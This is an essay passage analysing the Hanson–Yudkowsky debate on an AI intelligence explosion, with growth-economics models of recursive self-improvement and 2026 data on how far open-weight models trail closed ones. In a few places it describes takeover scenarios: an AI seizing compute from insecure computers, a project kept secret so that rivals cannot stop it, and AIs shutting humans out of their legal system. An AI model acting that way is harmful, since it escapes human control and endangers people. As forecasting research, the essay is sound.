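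The lottery comparison fails because the number isn't picked at random. People build AI, and they choose projects to suit their budgets and patience. Few investors would pay for a computation that takes a century, and developers who could finish in an hour would probably attempt something more ambitious. Chip factories and laboratory experiments also take weeks or months. Human timescales are therefore much more likely than a winning ticket, at least until AI also controls the projects, factories and experiments.

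In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky added several reasons to expect sudden jumps even without recursion. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already had in mind. If it then rented ten thousand times as much computing power, or seized it from poorly secured computers on the internet, it might need only five years, even if it ran only ten times as fast. Another jump might come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite both the standard textbook and its own code. He also thought that computers, which perform sequential steps millions of times faster than neurons, might already be fast enough for superhuman thought if anyone knew how to program them.

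Any one of these might be enough, so refuting one would not refute the forecast. But each could also turn out to be a single gain that does not compound, so Yudkowsky still needed a reason to think that further improvements would follow.

### What brains show about returns

Yudkowsky's evidence for the first step came from human evolution. He pointed out that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the difference does not seem to require a thousand times as many genes, but humans can make things that he considered "a thousand times as neat". He concluded that natural selection had not met diminishing returns in improving brains, at least up to the human level.

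Hanson thought the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show this, and asked whether anyone had published such a result. Yudkowsky knew of no research on the question, but replied that turning a chimpanzee's brain into a human one had clearly not taken a thousand times as much natural selection as producing the chimpanzee's. Six days later, Hanson wrote that he had "yet to comprehend this argument".

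Yudkowsky's argument lacks a unit of intelligence, so nobody can say whether the advance from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* was larger or smaller than the one before it. Comparing what humans and chimpanzees make does not solve this, because technology accumulates. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not make things a thousand times as neat as a chimpanzee's. Much of the difference comes from the growth of knowledge, which is the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, so he cannot also count it as evidence for the first. The evidence from evolution does make very steep diminishing returns unlikely, because if each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the last, humans would probably not have evolved yet.

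Because human minds have so many visible flaws, Yudkowsky thought returns would stay high for some way beyond the human level, though not necessarily forever. Scientists spend most of their time on false leads, silly ideas and ordinary life, and he guessed that removing this waste would speed up the thinking in science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible, but not much evidence of how quickly anyone could design one.

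### Easy gains and hockey sticks

Hanson called taking the low-hanging fruit first "a very fundamental cause of diminishing returns". Yudkowsky had written that returns diminish in human economies because of poor incentives, regulation, taxes and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which would affect a single mind. But a programmer who works alone also makes the easy improvements first, so the cause Hanson described could apply to a single mind too.

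Yudkowsky had a better reply in *Hard Takeoff*, where he asked why the easy gains should run out at or below the human level instead of far above it. Nothing about intelligence makes the human level a natural stopping point. But takeoff could still be slow if returns declined gradually all the way, as in the table.

In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson attacked the fourth step. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate. Investors who put in a million dollars would lose most of it in the slow cases and make billions in the fast ones. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if the chance of a fast case is only 0.1%. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models predict it. He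 added that nations and species also have complicated dynamics, but few grow a thousandfold.

Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, but pointed out that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had. His forecast requires only one AI to take off. If a thousand projects each had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Hanson's examples show that the chance for any one project is probably low, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had a way to estimate how low.

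### Testing theories on familiar cases

Hanson complained more generally that Yudkowsky had invented new concepts for a distant event. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (3 December), he wrote that people can make up theories far too easily, so they should first test those theories on familiar cases. For example, someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby before trusting the explanation.

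Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence. He had already made the point in a dialogue in *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where a sceptic watches early hominids and reasons from long experience of evolution that improvement takes millions of years. The sceptic sees no reason why brains should be different and finds the hominids' hand axes unimpressive. Hanson conceded that observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to foresee what humans would do.

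They also disagreed about whose theories had passed the test. Hanson relied on models of economic growth that hundreds of researchers had worked on for decades. Yudkowsky replied that all this experience concerned humans, and that Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers went beyond it. He thought his equation for uploaded engineers made fewer new assumptions. They discussed using a referee, and Hanson offered to send the question to his colleague Garrett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth.

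Hanson's rule would improve most forecasts, but it can fail for an event without close precedents. How much that matters depends on which past events count as precedents. Yudkowsky chose the origin of life and the origin of human minds, each of which changed the kind of process making improvements. Hanson chose the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which raised the growth rate.

### Hanson's forecast

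Hanson expected a fourth jump in growth. In *Wrapping Up* (7 December), he wrote that past trends suggested a transition some time in the next century. It would last several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times as fast. The economy was doubling about every 16 years at the time, and he guessed that after the transition it would double every week to every month.

He thought the most likely cause was whole-brain emulation, which would create uploads, which he called "ems", by scanning human brains. People could copy trained ems cheaply, and some ems would run faster than humans. Later, developers might make other kinds of AI by moving what ems know into newly designed minds.

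Hanson expected this world to keep its laws and property rights. Ems would need them to keep peace among themselves, so attacking humans would threaten the institutions the ems depended on. Even people who produced nothing could live well on a tiny share of that world's enormous wealth.

This is a very fast takeoff by most standards, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Ems who design chips and run on them would also have the kind of feedback that Yudkowsky called strong recursion. But the growth would spread through a whole economy of people, ems and companies that trade with one another. Growth is also shared in Yudkowsky's own example, where he put everyone on the planet on the new chips. His equation describes how fast the whole group speeds up, so he needed separate arguments that one member would pull ahead.

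### Whether one project could keep its gains

Yudkowsky thought that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. He observed that AI programs in 2008 sometimes used shared data but almost never used what another program had already learned from it. An AI could also change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI with different code. He therefore expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them.

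He also doubted that the economy would fill up with specialised AIs, each at human level in one field. Human skill in biology research, for example, draws on abilities that people use for everything else. He thought an AI with that skill alone was as unlikely as a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* (6 December) that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam and others on petrol. Once there are standards, competitors can copy and build on one another's work, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He thought academic AI researchers shared little because they cared more about writing papers than making useful systems, and he expected commercial developers to share much more.

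In November he had listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information, common standards and dependence on other companies keep competitors closer together. By the end of the debate, he thought the main question was whether AI would improve through architecture or through content, by which he meant the many small, separable things a system knows. A project with a much better architecture might leave everyone else behind. If progress came mostly from content, and developers shared it, the whole industry would advance together.

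Yudkowsky thought that humans would be in danger even then. AIs might share improvements, but nobody could install those improvements in a biological brain. He expected the AIs to agree to exclude humans from their legal system, and he didn't trust the institutions that Hanson relied on to prevent this.

### Where the two still differed

On 10 December, in *What Core Argument?*, Hanson estimated that an AI would have to become more than 10²⁰ times as capable to take over the world. That is about sixty doublings, or one every three hours to do it in a week. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He expected developers to spend some years getting an AI to a critical point. From there it would need to become between a hundred and a million times as capable to develop advanced nanotechnology, which would then make it far more powerful.

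The next day Yudkowsky added that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or one every five weeks over two years. Hanson expected the economy to double at least that fast. Economic output and an AI's capability are different quantities, but the two men no longer disagreed much about speed at the slow end of Yudkowsky's range. Hanson objected that if other people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was "hardly unheard-of".

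Hanson had also imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights, each doubling the power of its AI. He thought the resulting factor of a million was "nowhere near enough", but by Yudkowsky's figures it would be enough. Hanson's stronger objection was that he saw no evidence for so many powerful insights close together. In AI research he had seen mostly variations on a few old architectures. Yudkowsky maintained that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

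They debated this again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky defended the scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's AI learns to reprogram itself. He argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body.

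Hanson again compared the brain to a city, full of accumulated detail. He argued that machines would have to get most of that detail from people, and that a machine in a basement that tried to rediscover it all would stay far behind. He compared the scenario to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a handful of helpers. He noted that Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, and that farming spread about half through the first farmers taking land and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Hanson still thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and was glad that somebody was working on it.

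A 2013 Econlib post sided with Hanson, on the condition that superintelligence was possible, and objected that we learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would need far less observation than a human. This is another disagreement about how much a project can do alone.

The 2011 motion did not mention recursion, and agreeing on what the word meant would probably have changed neither forecast. Hanson could have accepted Yudkowsky's definition and still doubted that the feedback would be strong inside a small project, and Yudkowsky could have dropped the term without changing his expectations about insight, computing power and the difficulty of sharing. They spent several days of comments on what Engelbart had lacked, and agreeing on a definition would have saved some of that time.

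### How close the competitors are in 2026

So far, no AI project has pulled far ahead. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone could download and run it.

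Several people have measured how far such open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

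How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Estimates of the trend also differ. The LessWrong post found the smallest gap around January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the largest, nearly ten months, in December 2024 and gaps of about two to three and a half months by mid-2026. But all these gaps are under a year, and none suggests that one company is far ahead of the others.

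Hanson was largely right about sharing. Developers have settled on variations of one basic architecture, and released weights contain nearly everything a model has learned, which Yudkowsky thought AIs would find hard to trade. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an earlier model, Krywko (2026) noted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing its weights would let other organisations host and modify it. Yudkowsky was right that the skills would be combined in one system, since the leading systems are general models rather than collections of narrow specialists.

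On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be a partial "hit" against his analysis if an AI that could not usefully modify itself improved fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability, because its programmers kept improving it. He considered this possible but unlikely. Language models have mostly developed in this way. He thought such an AI could not go on improving smoothly to well above human level without an intelligence explosion.

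A lead of a few months becomes a larger advantage as progress speeds up. If a follower stays three months behind, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles every year, 8 times when it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times when it doubles every week. A race that looks close today could become very unequal at the growth rates Hanson himself expected. He would answer that copying could speed up too, so the follower need not stay three months behind. Faster copying depends on whether the leader's methods leak out or its models go on sale.

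The published gaps cannot settle this because they cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company whose AI did its own research could run it for months before releasing it, and rivals could not download its weights or study its answers in the meantime. The companies in these comparisons still depend on human researchers, published papers and outside chipmakers, and they need to sell their models soon after making them. The first sign of a local takeoff would probably be a growing gap between one company's private models and everything its rivals had, which would not show up in public benchmarks.

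## Measuring feedback by the returns on research

When the 2008 debate ended, Hanson still wanted to know where "fractional" feedback stops and "tremendous" feedback begins. Several people have since tried to replace "strong" with a number. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom described what such a number would mean, and later writers adopted one from the economics of innovation, which they could try to estimate.

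### Proportionality and reinvestment

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in explicit steps. The hardest step goes from AI a little beyond the human level to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. It depends on his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

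Suppose each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the newest machine is almost 11 times as intelligent as the first. A fairly small departure from the thesis is enough to stop this explosion. If each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), no machine ever becomes more than about 2.65 times as intelligent as the first.

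Chalmers's loop is the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, with *k* equal to 1. The successor can be a separate machine, so the loop does not require a mind to rewrite its own code. The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. It also needs a unit of intelligence but lacks one, as did Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted a later version of the thesis and asked a broader question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can invest computing power, speed or better algorithms to get more thinking done, and use that thinking to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. How much does it get back? He described three possible answers:

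- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. For example, an amount of work *w* might improve the AI only by log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs join a world economy that already grows exponentially, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was a fair account.
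- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly.

The last condition comes from Fermi's reactor, where about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fragments. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as these late neutrons arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI could rewrite code or rent servers much faster than it could build a chip factory, so two AIs with the same *k* could take off at very different speeds.

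By 2013, Yudkowsky had also adopted a much broader definition of self-improvement. In 2008 he had insisted on distinguishing the invention of agriculture from the rewriting of source code. Now he included an AI, or a whole population of AIs, that builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more server time. He rejected Mahoney's definition, which required an isolated program to increase its algorithmic complexity, because a machine could invent powerful technology without doing so. His argument therefore depended mainly on the size of the returns, rather than on whether the improvement was recursive in the earlier, narrower sense.

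Yudkowsky did not settle on a value for those returns. One difficulty is that the returns on computing power and the returns on better ideas can be very different, and an AI could invest in either. In chess, giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, which by itself would suggest that self-improvement slows down. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

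The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simpler formula in *Superintelligence* (2014): the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals *optimization power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The term "optimization power" was Yudkowsky's, though he used it for the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes.

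If a system does all its own design work, its optimization power may rise in proportion to its intelligence. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls fast enough, its intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. The formula usefully separates the effort an AI adds from the difficulty of the next improvement, but neither quantity has a unit, so it is hard to see how anyone could use the ratio to check a forecast.

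### An equation from growth economics

Economists already had a way to study how research effort turns into progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. Let *R* be research effort. Then

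dA/dt = *R*^*a* × *A*^(1−*b*).

The exponent *a* describes how much additional research effort speeds up progress. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. A 10% improvement always takes the same effort if *b* is 0, but with a higher *b*, each 10% improvement takes more effort than the last, so human researchers can sustain steady exponential progress only if their numbers keep growing.

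Now suppose AI does the research. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. In convenient units *R* = *A*, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = *A*^(1+*a*−*b*).

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *A*^(*a*−*b*). This rises as software improves if *a* is greater than *b*, and falls if *a* is smaller. The same condition in terms of the ratio *r* = *a*/*b* is that growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. (This *r* is not the ratio in the series for Yudkowsky's 1998 analysis, although both have a threshold at 1.)

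With *a* at 1 and *A* starting at 1, three values of *b* give the following results:

| *b* | *r* | Equation | *A* at time *t* | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | dA/dt = *A*^1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)², infinite at *t* = 2 | 29% shorter than the last |
| 1 | 1 | dA/dt = *A* | e^*t* | The same |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | dA/dt = *A*^0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 41% longer than the last |

At *t* = 1.9, *A* is 400 in the first case, about 6.7 in the second and 3.8 in the third.

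Mathematically, this is only a special case of Yudkowsky's dy/dt = *F*(*y*), in which *F* is a power of *y*. The threshold is a power of 1, as Moravec had found. The advantage is that the power now has two parts that people can estimate before AI does any research. When *a* is 1, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, whether humans or machines supply the effort.

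Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating progress from better software alone, with a fixed amount of hardware. The paper cites Good, a 2013 post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, and a MIRI report on progress in algorithms, but nothing by Yudkowsky. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with inventing it. The question therefore comes partly from the 2008 debate, and the equation comes from growth economics.

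### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes research papers. As with the uploaded engineers, progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

Estimating *r* for real software requires knowing how fast the software has improved and how fast cumulative research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every year, *r* is 2. If effort doubles every four months instead, *r* is two-thirds.

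Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance has fallen. For image recognition, the computing power needed for training halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or every 9 months by another estimate. For language translation it halved every 4 to 6 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though over a much shorter period. Epoch AI estimated 8 months for language models, with a range from 5 to 14. Allowing for improvements made after training, Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months.

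They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts *r* above 1. But some of that progress depended on researchers getting more hardware for experiments. With hardware fixed, they lowered the range to roughly 0.5 to 2, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

The difference between the two can be hard to notice at first. Suppose software quality is doubling in a month when AI takes over the research. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and without a physical limit the whole series of doublings would end in less than three months. A fizzle can also be faster than anything people have seen. With *r* at 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, the first year would include about 30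 doublings, or roughly five years of progress at the rate Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025. So *r* indicates whether progress speeds up, but the initial speed matters at least as much for how dangerous the first year would be.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the size of the explosion. They imagined AI that replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They varied the initial speed-up, the returns on research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. These estimates combine the simulations with their judgement about the inputs, and the evidence on the returns is weak.

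Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain how weak the evidence is in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. The central estimates were all above 1, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a value below 1. Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models use residual connections, which researchers first developed for computer vision.

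Their second method used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight, because it took about that share of the research budget. Converting the figures to continuous growth rates gives

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

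That is slightly below the threshold. But OpenAI also used ideas from universities and other companies, where effort probably grew more slowly. Including their effort would lower the denominator and might easily push *r* above 1.

Another problem is that the simple model treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher on language models. The paper therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. An efficiency gain is like adding researchers who can do the same tasks. Yudkowsky had made a similar point by comparing chimpanzees with humans. Eth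 and Davidson try to include capability by counting any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AIs would. That makes the equation consistent, but such a doubling is hard to measure before AI does the research.

### Computing power for experiments

The most important objection to a software intelligence explosion is that automated researchers need experiments. A company might run a million such researchers on its chips, but they would have to share a fixed amount of computing power for testing their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this limit and a shortage of training data as reasons software progress may slow down.

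In the milder version of the objection, extra researchers always help, but each one adds less than the last. Suppose research effort is *L*^(1/3) × *K*^(2/3), where *L* is the number of AI researchers and *K* is the computing power for experiments. If *K* is fixed, doubling the effort takes eight times as many researchers. Under this assumption, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates of *r* by three, which puts them all below 1.

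In the harsher version, fixed computing power sets a ceiling on effort. Economists often write the combined effort of two inputs that start out equally important as

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative and *L* grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to nothing and *R* approaches 2^(−1/*ρ*) times *K*. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson explains that if *ρ* is −0.2, an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The exact limit is 2⁵, or 32. It would be 4 if *ρ* were −0.5 and 1,024 if *ρ* were −0.1, so a small error in *ρ* changes the answer enormously.

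If software efficiency normally doubles every six months, even a 30-fold speed-up would make it double about every six days at first. But once effort reaches its ceiling, it can't keep pace as improvements get harder, so progress slows whatever the value of *r*.

One reply to the harsher version is that the ratio of researchers to computing power in AI has already changed by several orders of magnitude. If one could hardly replace the other, the scarcer input should have stopped progress by now. It hasn't, which suggests that *ρ* is closer to zero. The reply is weaker if the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown along with the available computing power, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have changed very little.

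Better researchers might also design each experiment more carefully to learn more from it, or stop it early when they see it will fail. Nobody has measured how much this could help.

The strongest reply, which Eth and Davidson make, is that better software reduces the computing power a typical experiment needs. If each doubling of *A* halves that requirement, effort in the milder version is (*A*)^(1/3) × (*A*)^(2/3), which equals *A*. The division by three disappears, and the condition is again that *r* be above 1. They similarly argue that training a new generation of AI, which can take months, could become faster as algorithms improve.

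I would put most of the disagreement here, on whether cheap experiments are good enough.

Researchers often test an idea on a small model and hope it also works on a large one. If it usually does, fixed hardware is a much less serious limit. If ideas often fail on large models, AI researchers will keep needing large experiments, and these will take less computing power only if developers stop making their largest models larger.

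Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly. Randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers could show how much a larger budget helps them find better algorithms. Other experiments could check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill admit that some tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

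### Several loops at once

Hardware would not stay fixed in practice. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields in which progress in one speeds up the others. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

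A simplified case with two fields shows why the combination matters. Assume *r* is 0.6 for both software and chips, with *a* at 1, so *b* is about 1.67. If only software improves, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate falls because it is proportional to *A*^(1−1.67). If chips improve equally fast, the AI researchers gain from both, so effort rises in proportion to *A*² and the growth rate rises in proportion to *A*^(2−1.67). Under these assumptions, the two values of *r* add up to 1.2, and growth accelerates because the sum is more than 1.

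In their own simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates each loop separately, giving software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower because they involve factories, whose delays correspond to the delayed neutrons in Yudkowsky's analogy with Fermi's reactor.

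Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI had come to the threshold by September 2026. They added up the strength of every path by which better software leads to further improvement, and called the acceleration self-sustaining if a 1% rise in *A* sped up improvement by more than 1% while human labour and computing power stayed fixed. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. By their calculation, for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, which doubles productivity every five points. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which doubles it every eight. They concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

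### Where the dividing line falls

These models supply much of what Hanson asked for. Suppose that better technology raises research effort as *A*^*c*, where *c* is below 1 if the technology does only part of the work. Growth then accelerates when *c* × *r* is above 1. Feedback is "fractional" when *c* is small. If doubling the quality of Engelbart's tools made his team 10% more productive, *c* would be about 0.14, and *r* would have to exceed about 7 for the tools to make growth accelerate.

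The same calculation works for Intel. Yudkowsky and Jed disagreed about *c*, which Intel could have measured. Yudkowsky guessed that computers a hundred times as fast would shorten each doubling from 18 months to 17. That puts *c* at about 0.012, so *r* would have to exceed 80. Jed's first answer, that the effect was close to linear, puts *c* near 1, so an *r* slightly above 1 would be enough.

Hanson had also doubted that a definition from a very simple model would extend to realistic ones. The network models extend it by adding up the effects of several quantities that grow together. But they make the threshold harder to locate, because each connection needs its own estimate and can change in strength. A loop may accelerate for a while and then run short of computing power or data.

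This measure separates feedback that overcomes diminishing returns from feedback that does not, whether or not a mind rewrites its own thinking, which is where Yudkowsky wanted to draw the line in 2008. Hanson's lathes and drills are on the same scale as a self-improving AI, but much lower. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more researchers because existing technology has not helped further research enough.

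An *r* above 1 for the whole field also doesn't mean that one company could take off alone. Companies depend on other people's work, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in UberTool, and these spillovers make *r* hard to estimate.

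## Defining self-improvement by how much research AI does alone

Estimating the returns on research takes years of data on effort and progress. Several writers have instead defined self-improvement by how much of the research AI can do without people. Laboratories can apply such a definition to themselves without knowing *r*, and some did in 2026. Their answers depended heavily on the definition they chose.

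### Yampolskiy's three levels

In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted programs that change themselves into three levels. *Self-modification* changes a program's code without improving it. Some computer viruses do this to avoid detection. *Self-improvement*, which he also called weak, tunes a program for its task, as when a genetic algorithm adjusts a few settings. The basic method stays the same, so the gains soon shrink. In *recursive* or strong self-improvement, a program repeatedly replaces its algorithm with a completely different one and gets better at improving itself as it goes. Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

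Yudkowsky had used "strong" in two other ways. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* counted any feedback into the improver as strong. In December 2008, he called feedback strong only if a little extra output greatly raised later growth. Neither definition requires a new algorithm. Yudkowsky's uploaded engineers have very strong feedback, since their speed approaches infinity within three years, but they would fail Yampolskiy's test because they still think the same way, only on faster chips.

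Yampolskiy also supposed that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns. This makes the definition depend on a point that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A program that rewrote itself from scratch ten times, gaining half as much each time as the time before, would not qualify. Nobody could be sure that a program qualified until it had been improving for a long time.

He made a more practical distinction between *direct* self-improvement, in which the system makes every modification itself, and *indirect* self-improvement, in which people and AI, or several AI systems, work together. He thought computer scientists were already doing a limited version of the indirect kind with ever-better software tools, but he hesitated to call it self-improvement because their own minds stayed the same.

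### Measuring takeoff by the world economy

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined the speed of a takeoff by economic growth, regardless of who does the research. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained.

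This definition refers only to a result, so it doesn't need the word "recursion". It applies whether the growth comes from an AI that rewrites itself, from uploads or from ordinary robots. People who disagree about what counts as recursive could still bet on it and settle the bet with economic statistics. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets it beside Bostrom's definitions, under which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a slow one takes decades or centuries. A takeoff of a few years could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

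Christiano's definition can also be surprisingly strict. Suppose that the growth rate rises by the same factor *m* every year, and measure growth in doublings. If the economy doubles once in a particular year, it grew by 1/*m* of a doubling in the year before, 1/*m*² in the year before that, and so on. The takeoff is slow if the four preceding years add up to at least one doubling:

1/*m* + 1/*m*² + 1/*m*³ + 1/*m*⁴ ≥ 1.

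The sum is about 1.03 when *m* is 1.9 and about 0.94 when *m* is 2, so growth that speeds up twofold every year is too abrupt to count as slow. Hanson expected the economy's doubling time to fall from 16 years to a month or less. If growth sped up by the same factor each year, this fall would have to take at least about eight years to count as slow, and he expected the transition to last "several years". So Hanson may have been forecasting a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though he argued against FOOM.

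Such a jump has precedents, but only in prehistory and the earliest civilisations. AI Impacts applied the same ratio to older, slower economies, looking for periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found that this seemed to have happened only twice, once between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably once in the six thousand years before that.

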